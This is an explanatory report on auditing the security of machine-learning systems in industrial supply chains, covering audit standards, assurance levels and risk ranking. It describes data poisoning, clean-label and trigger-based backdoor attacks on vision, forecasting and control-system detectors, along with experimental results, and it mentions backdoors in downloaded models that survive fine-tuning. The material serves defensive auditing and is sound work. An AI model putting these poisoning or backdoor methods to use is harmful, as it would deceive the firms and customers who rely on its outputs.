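# Security auditing of machine-learning systems in industrial supply chains

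## Machine learning in production and sourcing, and what a security audit is

Manufacturers use machine-learning systems to inspect parts, predict when machines will fail, forecast demand and choose suppliers. Unlike an ordinary program, which an engineer writes line by line, a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from examples. Those examples often come from other firms, as do many of the models. A security audit of such a system is an independent examination against stated criteria, in which the auditor gathers evidence and reports a conclusion. The hardest questions with learned systems are whether somebody could tamper with the data, the model or the software, whether the firm would notice, and whether it has already happened. Security also covers stolen data and lost service.

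### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training sets those numbers. Take an invented firm that makes pump housings and wants a camera to reject the cracked ones. Each training example pairs a photograph $x_i$ with a label $y_i$, "sound" or "defective". The training software runs the photograph through the function $f$, measures the error $\ell$ between the output and the label, nudges the parameters $\theta$ to shrink that error, and repeats this many thousands of times. It is searching for the parameters with the lowest average error over all $n$ examples:

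$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In this formula, the labels stand in for the truth, and no term refers to an actual crack. If somebody has marked cracked housings as sound, the software will fit the parameters to those wrong labels too. Poisoning, the deliberate manipulation of training data or the training process, exploits this.

Few factories train a model from scratch. Training a general model on a very large dataset costs so much that only a few organisations do it, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026). Other organisations start from a trained model and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from their own task. Fine-tuning can change all the model's parameters, or it can leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter, which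 works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on.

How much fine-tuning a factory needs is unsettled. *Are Foundation Models Ready for Industrial Defect Recognition?* (2025) reports that none of the general-purpose models it tested detected the defects in ultrasound-type images from real production, although results on public datasets confirmed that the set-up worked. The paper suggests fine-tuning on images closer to the industrial ones. By contrast, *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026) points to AnomalyDINO, a method that gets strong results without fine-tuning by using the frozen features of DINOv2, a downloaded vision model, to spot anomalies. With or without fine-tuning, the factory depends on a model file that someone else made.

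Inference is the use of the finished model. The camera photographs a new housing, the function returns a score, and a gate pushes the housing off the line if the score passes a threshold. The parameters stay the same until the firm retrains the model by repeating the training with newer data. It does this because a new lamp or a worn tool can make last year's photographs a poor guide to this year's housings. Such a change over time in the data or the process, whatever its cause, is called drift. Drift is among the main risks listed in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance for operators of critical infrastructure from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight other agencies from seven countries.

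### Four uses in industry

Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment. According to CISA, predictive models are typically used at this level, on or near the factory floor, while language models are used in the business systems above it. Camera inspection and failure prediction are factory-floor uses, while forecasting and sourcing are closer to the work of the purchasing office.

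*PatchFlow* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a camera-inspection detector for surface defects in die castings. One of the researchers works at a Stellantis casting plant. The detector combines a generic pretrained feature extractor, a network that turns patches of a picture into descriptive numbers, with an adapter that adjusts those numbers for product images. On the public benchmark MVTec AD it reached an AUROC of 99.28%, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen defective image above a randomly chosen sound one. This result covers ordinary defects and has little bearing on images prepared to mislead the detector.

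Failure prediction replaces repairing a machine after it breaks and servicing it on a fixed schedule. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* (2025) notes that scheduled servicing often leads to unnecessary work. A model can use sensor data to identify when a machine needs attention. CISA and its partners describe a fictional operator who wants 30 days' warning of a generator failure, 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. They identify replacing equipment too early as the risk of a wrong prediction. Factories rarely share the data used to predict failures. The sensor and maintenance records used in *Long Horizon Transformer Quantile Fault Prediction for Multi Site Industrial Predictive Maintenance* (2026) remain proprietary because they contain commercially sensitive information, and factories will probably be reluctant to share such records with an outside auditor too.

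Firms with daily data usually retrain a shared demand-forecasting model once a week because they assume that fresher training makes forecasts better, according to *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (Zanotti, 2025). Zanotti tested this assumption on 28,298 daily series from Walmart stores and 15,053 weekly series mostly from online sellers, using ten kinds of model and retraining schedules that ranged from continuous to none for a year. For most models, the accuracy of single-value forecasts hardly changed, falling by less than 5% even with no retraining, but forecasts of the likely range got worse on the daily data as retraining became rarer. Demand in both datasets was stable, so the result may not hold for a factory with erratic orders. Retraining frequency also matters for security, because each retraining is an opportunity for altered data to enter the model, and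 a firm that retrains weekly creates 52 such opportunities a year.

In sourcing, supplier scores can be wrong even without an attack. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023) describes a company whose products last 20 to 25 years but whose records system is five years old; a score computed from that system favours the newer suppliers. In *One for All* (2025), language models sort suppliers into four grades, from good to poor, and delivery status carries about 26% of the weight, so whoever controls the delivery records has considerable influence over the grade.

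Companies also use language models to read contracts and offers. One car maker used a model to search thousands of supplier contracts and found millions of dollars in agreed price reductions that its buyers had never claimed, according to *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (2025). Companies could also let models negotiate. In the experiments of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), the least capable models accepted contracts that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% or less for stronger models. Someone who could secretly replace the model behind a buyer's agent with a weaker one would therefore have a financial motive to do so.

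### Two supply chains

The invented pump-housing maker receives raw castings from foundries, machines and inspects them, and sells the finished housings to pump manufacturers. A separate supply chain provides the data, models, software and equipment for its machine-learning systems.

The invented firm inspects housings with a vision model that it downloaded and fine-tuned on 100,000 images labelled by a contractor. For forecasting, it retrains a model every week on delivery data that its suppliers report. The firm observed neither the vision model's original training nor the contractor's labelling. Brintrup and colleagues observe that large-scale labelling often goes to people who don't know enough about the subject, and that the customer can hardly monitor or validate the work. If a hairline crack is labelled "sound", the firm can't tell from the file whether the label is a mistake or sabotage.

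Some companies in a supply chain supply both goods and data about them. A foundry that ships castings also reports when it shipped them, and if it is often late, it has a reason to report false dates. The invented firm can measure a casting on arrival, but it has only the supplier's report and any evidence in its own goods-in log to establish the dispatch date. Brintrup and colleagues describe a more serious case from the food industry, in which a manufacturer builds an allergen system on what other manufacturers report about their ingredients, and one omission upstream can leave an allergen off the label.

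Software makes the second chain long. Cesarano and Monperrus measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects for AI systems. Those projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. With indirect dependencies included, the total is 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. The stack includes parts for language-model applications that a camera on a machining line does not need, so the invented firm's total would be smaller, but still far more code than anyone there could read. Models can also carry hostile code. Cesarano and Monperrus cite researchers' disclosure in February 2024 that about one hundred models on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, contained code that let an attacker run programs on any machine that loaded them.

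Equipment is the least visible way for machine learning to enter a factory. CISA warns that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. A factory can therefore acquire a model inside a machine that nobody bought as an AI system. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) treats the spread of work across many firms as an auditing problem in its own right and calls for better audit mechanisms.

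### What sets a security audit apart

In machine learning, "audit" often means something broader than a security audit. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) uses the word for any systematic examination of how a model performs and behaves, including its fairness, privacy, transparency and security. A security audit has a narrower subject and a stricter form, which comes from older professions. ISO, the international standards organisation, defines an audit in its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the criteria. ISO wrote the guidelines for management systems, meaning a firm's policies and processes, but permits their use for other audits if the planners consider what special competence the work requires,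 which is considerable for a fine-tuned vision model.

Several other activities resemble a security audit, and vendors sometimes sell them under that name. The table compares them for the invented firm.

| Activity | Question at the invented firm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Do the safeguards around the two models meet the written requirements? | An independent conclusion with evidence behind it |
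| Penetration test | Can hired testers break into the image store within two weeks? | The ways in that the testers found |
| Model evaluation | What share of cracked housings does the model catch on test images? | Performance figures |
| Certification | Will an outside body confirm in writing that the firm meets a given standard? | A certificate |
| Risk assessment | Which attacks are likely, and how much harm would each do? | A ranking of risks |
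| Continuous monitoring | Does anything look wrong today? | Alarms and logs |

An auditor can use penetration tests, model evaluations, risk assessments and certificates as evidence, but they differ in strength. A clean penetration test shows only that particular testers found no way in during the time they had. It doesn't cover the labelling contractor's staff, who already have the images. A good evaluation score is weak evidence against well-hidden tampering, because a model that fails only on housings with a particular mark will still score well on test images without the mark. A risk assessment rests on estimates about the future, so the auditor checks whether the firm made one and acted on it. A certificate normally results from an audit and covers only what the standard requires.

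Monitoring is the easiest to mistake for an audit, since both involve logs. In CISA's example of a maintenance model, the operator uses statistical process control to catch outlying predictions, watches a dashboard, and records timestamps, inputs and outputs. The people doing this run the system and don't assess it against criteria, but an auditor will want their records months later. The nine agencies don't separate these activities strictly. They recommend regular security audits, or proof that the vendor conducts them, but place simulated attacks under monitoring.

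### Who conducts the audit

ISO classifies audits by the party behind them. In a first-party or internal audit, the invented firm examines itself, using its own staff or people it hires. In a second-party audit, a customer or someone acting for it examines the firm. For example, a pump manufacturer might want to know how far to trust the camera that inspects the housings it buys. In a third-party audit, the examiner is a public authority or an independent auditing organisation, such as one that certifies firms.

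The invented firm is also a customer, so it can send its own auditors to the labelling contractor and the foundries if its contracts allow it. It has no comparable power to audit the publisher of a free vision model.

### Criteria, evidence and assurance

An audit needs criteria precise enough that two auditors would interpret them the same way. "A second person must approve every change to a label" is precise enough, whereas "The training data must be secure" is too vague. The approval requirement is also an example of a control, a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a security failure. Evidence consists of records, statements and other information that the auditor can verify. The auditor compares the evidence with each criterion to produce findings, then weighs the findings together to reach a conclusion.

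IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the international standard that accountants follow for assurance work outside financial statements, distinguishes the quantity of evidence from its quality. For example, an auditor could have a thousand screenshots and still have poor evidence if they all came from the one employee under suspicion.

The label rule also shows the difference between design and operating effectiveness. To assess design, the auditor asks whether the rule would stop one dishonest person if everybody followed it. It would not if the same person held both accounts. To assess operating effectiveness, the auditor asks whether the rule worked throughout a period, and might check a sample of the past year's label changes for the second approval. Cloud auditing already makes this distinction. Germany's information security office (BSI) publishes a catalogue of cloud criteria, C5,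 and its *C5 introduction* explains that auditors check whether a provider meets the criteria at the time of the investigation and, in some engagements, whether it also met them in the past. BDO's *BSI C5*, an audit firm's description of the service, calls the design assessment Type 1 and the assessment of effectiveness over a period Type 2. A Type 1 audit would provide little assurance about the invented firm's forecasting model, because the firm replaces that model every week and something could go wrong in any of those weeks.

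An audit can also aim for either of the two levels of assurance that IAASB offers, neither of which is a guarantee. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a direct opinion, such as that the firm's account of its labels is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk, and reports only whether they found anything that suggests a material misstatement.

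The definitions contain no percentages, but an example can illustrate the gap. Suppose someone has flipped 100 of the invented firm's 100,000 labels, and the auditor re-inspects a random sample. With 500 images, the chance of including at least one flipped label is about $1 - 0.995^{100}$, or 39%. With 3,000 images, it is about $1 - 0.97^{100}$, or 95%. Both figures assume that the auditor recognises a wrong label on sight, which is optimistic for hairline cracks.

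Assurance engagements also differ in who measures first. In what the IAASB calls an attestation engagement, the invented firm would declare, for instance, that no label had changed since delivery, and the auditor would test that declaration. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. The definition of assurance excludes consulting and also agreed-upon procedures, in which the practitioner carries out a fixed list of checks. A firm that pays for an "AI security review" of either kind may get useful advice, but its customers get no assurance conclusion to rely on.

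Sometimes the evidence needed for either level does not exist. If a qualified conclusion would not be enough for the report's readers, the standard requires the practitioner to disclaim a conclusion or, where the law allows, withdraw from the engagement. This could happen at the invented firm if the publisher of the downloaded vision model kept no training records that an auditor could examine.

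## Data manipulation, poisoning and backdoors

Data manipulation is any deliberate alteration of data that a system learns from or acts on. Poisoning is manipulation aimed at a model's training. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. An auditor needs to distinguish these because they leave different traces, and some don't show up in the figures that firms usually check.

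### The formal definition

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write poisoning as two nested problems. With $A$ standing for the attacker's goal, they take this form:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; A(\theta^*) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}\big(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta\big)$$

The right-hand part describes the victim's ordinary training. $D$ is the set of clean training records, and $D_p$ is the set the attacker controls, which becomes $D_p^{\delta}$ after the attacker makes changes $\delta$. The victim trains on $D$ and $D_p^{\delta}$ together to find the parameters $\theta$ that minimize the training error $\mathcal{L}$. The resulting model has parameters $\theta^*$. The left-hand part describes the attacker's choice of the changes $\delta$ that will make $A$ as large as possible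 once training is over.

The attacker has two limits: $\Delta$ is the set of changes they can make, and $p$ is the share of the training records they control. Suppose the attacker is an employee of the labelling contractor who handles 2,000 of the invented firm's 100,000 images. Then $p$ is 2%, and $\Delta$ contains changes to labels but not to photographs.

The attacker in this formula influences the model only through the data, which makes the best attack very hard to compute. Even choosing the most damaging labels to flip is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient general method for it. But much weaker attacks can still do damage, and several of the experiments described below did so with records picked at random.

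### Attacks on accuracy, on chosen cases and through triggers

The types of poisoning differ in what $A$ measures. In an indiscriminate attack, $A$ is the model's error on ordinary, clean inputs. An attacker might use this to make the invented firm's camera useless, but the firm would probably notice because the camera would do badly on test images. Cinà and colleagues also mention a variant that slows the model's predictions, which could be just as disruptive on a moving production line.

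A targeted attack makes the model fail on chosen cases while it goes on working for the rest. The attacker then minimises a sum of two errors:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(V, \theta^*) + L(V_t, \theta^*)$$

$V$ is a set of ordinary test cases with their true labels. $V_t$ contains the chosen cases with the labels the attacker wants, such as cracked housings of one design marked "sound". The first term keeps the ordinary test score good, which is one of the attacker's two goals.

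A backdoor attack has the same formula, except that the cases in $V_t$ carry the trigger. The attacker therefore has to act twice, first to get the trigger into the training data and then to put it on the part or image that the model should misjudge. A targeted attack requires only tampering with the training data. Some triggers are harder to spot than others. An auditor might notice a small patch repeated across hundreds of training images, but would not notice a faint distortion spread over the whole picture. A natural feature used as a trigger, such as a foundry's casting mark, would look as if it belonged there.

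Checking labels doesn't catch everything either. In the simplest attacks the labels are wrong, so a competent second inspector could find them. In a clean-label attack, every label is right and the attacker changes the examples very slightly. One method, feature collision, works on the descriptive numbers $\phi$ that a vision model computes from a picture:

$$\min_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \big\| \phi(x + \delta) - \phi(z) \big\|_2^2$$

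Here $x$ is a correctly labelled training picture and $z$ is the picture the attacker wants the model to misclassify. The attacker alters $x$ until the model represents the two almost identically, though a person can still tell them apart. If $x$ shows an intact housing and $z$ a cracked one, the trained model will tend to classify $z$ as intact. The method works less well when the attacker doesn't know the exact vision model, or when training changes it. A factory that downloads a public model and keeps its parameters frozen removes both obstacles, since anyone can download the same file.

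### Manipulated inputs at the time of use

An attacker can also leave training alone and alter the finished model's inputs, which researchers call evasion. For example, a foundry might disguise a crack before the casting reaches the camera. This leaves the model intact, so the errors stop when the altered inputs stop, whereas a poisoned model stays faulty until someone repairs or replaces it. Evidence of evasion is in the logs of live inputs, not in the training archive.

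Some energy-intensive plants shift production to hours when they expect electricity to be cheap. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) distorted the price forecasts used for this scheduling. When the changes were small enough to be hard for a human user to notice, the plants still kept about 90% of the financial advantage of flexible scheduling over steady operation.

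When a model keeps learning from the data it acts on, training and use are no longer clearly separate. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) describes a supermarket whose demand model adapts to each day's sales, and an attacker who can fake the sales figures for three weeks. In one version of the attack, the model adapted to the false low demand and its built-in monitor raised no alarm. In another, the researchers could find no way to lower the recommended stock without setting off the monitor. A delivery date at the invented firm is likewise both an input to this week's forecast and a training record for next week's model, so an auditor has to check both uses.

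### Four hard cases, and whether intent matters

A foundry that understates its delays is manipulating data, because it deliberately alters data that the invented firm's systems act on. This is true even if the foundry knows nothing about the firm's software. Whether it is also poisoning depends on the foundry's purpose, which cannot be determined from the records alone. If the foundry wants the forecasting model to learn that its deliveries are punctual, it is poisoning the model. If it only wants a better score from this month's records, it is manipulating inputs, and the model learns from the false dates as a side effect.

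A miscalibrated sensor that records readings 3% too high is a fault, not manipulation, because nobody chose the error. But an employee could cause the same error on purpose by turning the adjustment screw, and the archived readings alone wouldn't show which had happened.

Careless labelling can do a great deal of harm, but it isn't poisoning. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), all of BSI, write in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that unintended errors can affect as many as 30% of the labels in a dataset. Some of the attacks that researchers simulate resemble careless labelling. For example, Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, picked training images at random and gave each a random wrong label.

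The hardest case to classify is a foundry that sends only its best castings while the firm collects training images. The photographs are genuine and the labels are correct, but the foundry has changed the make-up of the dataset. This still fits the formula, since the foundry controls a share of the records and can choose the ones that suit it. If it does so to influence the model, it seems reasonable to call this poisoning, but many suppliers would send good samples out of politeness. The selection would also not always benefit the foundry. A model trained on both sound and defective parts would have few examples of this foundry's typical flaws and might later let them through. A detector trained only on normal parts would learn too narrow a range of normal variation and would start rejecting the foundry's average castings.

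A model learns the same thing from a given set of records whether the errors in them are deliberate or accidental. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, therefore test compromised logs and honest labelling errors together, as "contamination". For most audit criteria, the auditor doesn't need to establish intent either. If 40 label changes lack the required second approval, the finding is the same whether the cause was sabotage or haste. Intent does matter when the firm decides who is to blame, and therefore whether to end a contract, claim damages or call the police.

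The auditor has to allow for intent when deciding where to look. Careless errors tend to scatter, so a random sample gives a fair estimate of how common they are. A saboteur would put errors where few people check, perhaps in one rare type of defect from one foundry, and a random sample of the whole archive could easily miss them. The auditor should therefore plan for a deliberate opponent, even without proof that there was one. If evidence of intent turns up, the auditor should recheck everything else the same person handled.

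### Who can reach the data, and why they might alter it

The table lists the parties that could tamper with the fictional firm's models. It includes an integrator, a company the firm might hire to train and install the camera system.

| Party | What it can reach | What it might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Its own delivery dates; the castings that the firm photographs for training | A better score, more orders, fewer rejected castings |
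| Labelling contractor | The labels, and the images while it holds them | Less work per image, or a bribe from a foundry |
| Integrator | The training process and the finished model | Acceptance of a poor system, or hidden control over it |
| Insider | The image archive, the sensors and the alarm thresholds | Revenge, money, or cover for bad work |
| Outside attacker | Public datasets and models, and whatever a break-in opens up | Ransom, sabotage, or an advantage for a competitor |

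A supplier that contributes only a small share of a model's data may still be able to manipulate its results. *IndirectAD* (2025) tested an attack that promotes a chosen product in online consumer recommendations, using four public datasets and three recommender models, and raised the product's exposure with as little as 0.05% poisoned data. That figure may not carry over to supplier ratings. But a foundry whose score rests on its own reports is in a stronger position than such an attacker, because it writes nearly all the records about itself.

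The integrator has the most power. According to Cinà and colleagues, a firm that outsources training never learns which data the trainer used and can only test the accuracy of the model it gets back. A dishonest integrator would make sure that the accuracy was good. It could also edit the finished parameters directly. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) points out that this bypasses every check on training records, and describes models that appear harmless until an attacker flips a single bit in them. Publishers of base models have a similar opportunity, since some backdoors survive when customers fine-tune those models.

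Insiders need less skill. In *Security and Privacy of Digital Twins for Advanced Manufacturing*, Zemskov, Fu and colleagues (2024) note that employees can often reach sensors and other devices, and that people with full access to operational technology can replace devices or change their software. They add that a dishonest equipment maker could build a compromised component into a machine before delivering it.

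Poisoning may not be worth the effort for outside attackers. Smith and Ingram (2025), of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, argue in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematically optimised ones, provided that the attacker can get in, for example through a compromised software package. Someone who can overwrite the invented firm's model file, or raise the score at which the gate rejects a housing, does not need to poison anything. It would therefore be a mistake for an audit to concentrate on exotic attacks and neglect passwords.

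### A simple baseline

Khan and Abusaqer's experiment shows the basic difference between bad labels and backdoors. They poisoned 5%, 10% or 20% of a set of 8,000 small pictures, trained three standard classifiers on it, and tested each model on 2,000 clean pictures. One series used handwritten digits and the other used clothing.

Wrong labels hurt some models much more than others. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of logistic regression on the digits fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. The accuracy of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, fell only from 94.8% to 94.0%.

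To create the backdoor, the researchers added a white square to one corner of the poisoned pictures and gave them all the same label. At every poisoning rate, every model then gave that label to between 96.7% and 100% of test pictures with the square. Accuracy on clean pictures barely changed. With 5% poisoning, the random forest gave the chosen label to every test picture with the square and still classified 94.8% of clean digits correctly, no worse than before.

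The pictures are tiny and the trigger is conspicuous, and even the lowest rate means altering about 400 images. At the hypothetical firm, 5% would be 5,000 photographs, more than most single attackers could change. Still, the experiment shows that a backdoor doesn't require a complicated model or a clever attacker.

### Experiments on control systems

The most detailed industrial evidence comes from a small water-treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. Its public dataset, SWaT, contains seven days of normal sensor readings and four days with 36 attacks, such as falsely reporting a low water level so that a tank overflows. Researchers use the dataset to test anomaly detectors, which learn the plant's normal operation and raise an alarm when readings depart from it.

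Ozbek and colleagues trained 11 such detectors on normal readings to which they had added attack readings presented as normal. The added readings equalled 1% to 10% of the clean training set. The researchers scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of attacks it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. A perfect detector has an F1 of 1.

Adding only 1% of randomly chosen attack records to the training data lowered one detector's score from 0.848 to 0.335. This detector compares each reading with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so once attack readings are stored as examples of normal, the next attack has close neighbours and looks ordinary. A neural network that examines readings in sequence performed best with clean training data, but its score fell from 0.881 to 0.440. Methods that summarise the whole dataset lost much less. Principal component analysis,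 which keeps only the main patterns in the readings, started at 0.813 and never lost more than 0.045. Isolation forest lost nothing, but it already missed about 42% of attacks when trained on clean data.

A factory that chose its detector by clean test scores would therefore have picked one of the most fragile. The researchers set the alarm thresholds with clean data, which may make the results look better than they would be in practice, since a careless or dishonest export could corrupt those data too. They also used only one dataset and did not search for the most harmful records. Adding mild random noise to genuine readings instead had little effect, though they tested only one noise level.

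*Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) considers a more constrained attacker, who can't write to the archive and can falsify only one sensor. The detector retrains regularly, but only on readings that raised no alarm, so the attacker has to move the false readings in small steps so that a later, larger falsification will pass as normal. The researchers simulated seven of the SWaT attacks with two methods of choosing the steps and with detectors that examined between 2 and 30 readings at a time. The simpler method succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations of attack and detector, and the more elaborate one in 20. One attack failed with both methods whenever the detector examined more than two readings at a time.

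Those success rates are less alarming than they look, because the attacker knew everything about the detector, including when it would retrain. In tests on artificial signals, many of the attacks also needed several times more poisoned data than the original training set contained, and a plant's operators might well notice something before then. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested the same kind of detector on the same plant and found workable poison for only four of ten attacks. Most of the ten involved readings far beyond anything in the training data, and the study had to scale them down so that poisoning had a chance of working. It concludes that detectors of this type "cannot easily be manipulated".

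The results differ so much partly because the attackers had different access. An attacker who can add records to the archive can do serious damage with 1%, while one who has to work through a sensor must get past the detector's own filter and may fail. The list of people who can write to the archive is therefore one of the more useful documents for an auditor.

### Experiments on forecasts

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BACKTIME*, planted backdoors in models that forecast several related quantities at once. They used three road-traffic datasets, one weather dataset and one from electricity transformers. In the main tests, they poisoned 3% of the time steps in 30% of the variables by inserting a short, faint trigger followed by the false future values they wanted the model to predict.

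On one of the traffic datasets, clean models had an average error of 17.3 on ordinary data, and the backdoored models were slightly worse at 18.2. When the trigger appeared, the backdoored models' forecasts differed from the attacker's chosen pattern by 17.5 on average, about as close as clean models came to the real values. The attack was still effective when the share of poisoned time steps was halved to 1.5%, and two standard anomaly detectors did little better than guessing at finding the altered segments.

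Lin and colleagues also found that the moments a clean model already predicted badly were the easiest to poison. If that holds for orders and deliveries, which they didn't test, a factory with erratic demand would be more exposed than one with steady demand. Their forecasts covered only 12 time steps, but *BadTime* (2025) extends the method to 720.

Cruder attacks can distort forecasts too. In *Bi-Level Poisoning Attack Model and Countermeasure for Appliance Consumption Data* (2021), poisoning 10% of the data changed a simple model's predictions of household energy use by up to 287%, though the typical change was smaller. A planner would surely question a forecast that had nearly quadrupled. A 5% shift in a foundry's favour would be more worrying for the invented firm, because nobody would query it.

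### Experiments on inspection and robots

Research on visual inspection deals more with how contamination enters a model than with how much a factory would lose. Some inspection systems store small patches of normal training images and compare each new part with them. *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* (2026) stresses that these patches serve as references for as long as the system runs. If an image of a cracked housing gets into the "normal" set, a patch showing the crack can become one of those references. Selecting patches for variety makes this worse, because defects look unlike the other patches and are therefore more likely to be chosen. Removing the contaminated patches improved detection in all 12 comparisons, but the cleanest set did not always perform best, presumably because strict cleaning also removes unusual but sound examples.

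*BadSAD* (2024) applies a backdoor to a detector that places normal images near a central point $c$ and calls an image abnormal when it lies too far away. The attacker trains the model so that a defective image with the trigger, $X_t$, lands inside the permitted distance $\tau$:

$$\big\| \phi(X_t; \theta) - c \big\|^2 < \tau$$

Defective images without the trigger still set off the alarm. The attack assumes that the attacker fully controls training and can change the training objective. At the invented firm, a dishonest integrator would have that control, but a labelling contractor would not.

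Backdoors can also make a machine move wrongly. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack on robot arms that learn a task from recorded demonstrations. The attacker places an object in an unimportant part of the workspace and alters only one segment of the recorded movement so that the task fails. The altered movement stays within what the arm can physically do, so a check for impossible motions would not detect it.

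### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Every industrial result above comes from an experiment, while the real cases that Cinà and colleagues list all come from public internet services. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with users, picked up offensive statements, and chatbots in China and South Korea did the same. The survey also mentions manipulation of a search engine's automatic suggestions. In another case, extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens with an antisemitic label to corrupt Google's image search.

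The lack of known cases in factories is weak evidence that factories are safe. The internet cases came to light because the results were public and offensive. If a sabotaged inspection camera passed one foundry's cracked housings, the manufacturer would receive a few more customer complaints, which it would probably attribute to bad castings. A manufacturer that did discover sabotage would have little reason to announce it. Attackers have reached industrial equipment by other means. Zemskov and colleagues cite Triton, malware that used two previously unknown flaws to run its own code on Triconex industrial controllers. Triton did not attack a learned model, but an intruder with that kind of access could also falsify the readings from which a model learns.

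## What an audit should examine

An attacker could tamper with the data, the model file or the settings around them, so the auditor has to examine everything from the system's purpose to its supplier contracts. Doing this thoroughly for every model would cost more than most factories could justify. The auditor therefore starts by ranking the models by the consequences of failure.

### Ranking systems by consequence

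The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) recommends defences in proportion to the risk and consequences of a compromise. CISA and its partners define risk as the probability of an event combined with its magnitude. The probability of poisoning is guesswork because there are no documented factory cases, so consequence is the safer basis for a ranking.

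CISA sorts industrial uses of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard hierarchy that runs from sensors and motors at level 0, through controllers and the supervision of a line or a site, to business networks at levels 4 and 5. The level gives a first guess at a system's risk, since a model close to the machines can do physical harm. A better guide is whether the system is passive, giving recommendations to people, or active, directly influencing control. For example, the invented firm's demand forecast belongs at level 4 and only advises a planner. If somebody connected it to the ordering software, it could order thousands of castings overnight and would still be at level 4. CISA warns that problems with active systems can escalate before operators know about them.

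Suppose the invented firm also has a model that predicts machine failures and can stop a machining line, and a language model that summarises suppliers' offers. A ranking might look like this:

| System | What it can do unaided | Worst plausible result | How the firm would find out | Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Nothing; a planner reads it | Surplus stock or a shortage | Stock counts, within weeks | Light |
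| Offer reader | Nothing; a buyer reads it | A bad contract | Perhaps at the next tender | Moderate |
| Failure prediction | Stop a machining line | Lost production or a broken machine | Almost at once | High |
| Inspection camera | Pass or reject a housing | A cracked housing in a customer's pump | A complaint, perhaps years later | Full |

In the camera audit, the auditor should spend most of the time on cracked housings that the camera wrongly passes, because nobody may notice the crack until a pump fails. Other failures are easier to notice. If the camera wrongly rejects sound housings, the scrap bin fills up and somebody investigates. A stopped production line is more dramatic than a missed crack, but everyone notices it within minutes and a manager can restart it.

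The auditor should also check that an "advisory" system only advises. If the planner accepted all of last year's 52 forecasts unchanged, the model was in effect placing the orders. A system's rank can also change when it takes on new tasks. CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. If the offer reader were used to judge whether a proposed alloy could withstand the pressure in a pump, it would need more than moderate scrutiny.

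Rank also determines how much testing is worth doing. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes the audit catalogue of TÜV AUSTRIA, an inspection and certification company. The catalogue bases minimum performance requirements on a risk analysis and uses statistical tests to check whether a model meets them. In the paper's example, the requirement is 90% accuracy and the model gets 94% of the test cases right. With 100 cases this isn't convincing, because a model that was only 90% accurate would do at least as well about 12% of the time. With 200 cases the figure drops to about 3%, below the usual 5% threshold.

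Stricter requirements take many more test samples. To show with 95% confidence that the camera misses fewer than 1% of cracked housings, the auditor would need to test 299 cracked housings with no misses. To show that it misses fewer than 0.1%, the auditor would need 2,995, again with no misses. The hypothetical firm may not have that many cracked housings, and if it doesn't, it should not promise its customers the lower figure. For the forecast, the auditor probably only needs to confirm that a person makes the decision, find out who can change the data, and compare a few weeks' forecasts with actual sales.

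### The system, part by part

The table below is for a system at the top of the ranking. The row on model files mentions a checksum, which is a short code computed from a file. If anybody alters the file, the code changes.

| Part | Question to ask | Evidence to demand | Test to run | What a pass leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and consequences of failure | What happens to a housing, a machine or an order if the model is wrong? | Written purpose, failure analysis, minimum performance figures | Trace ten recent outputs to what people or machines did with them | That nobody will find a new use for the output |
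| Data sources | Who can add or change records? | List of sources and of accounts with write access | Compare a sample of reported delivery dates with the goods-in log | That the source was honest before the data arrived |
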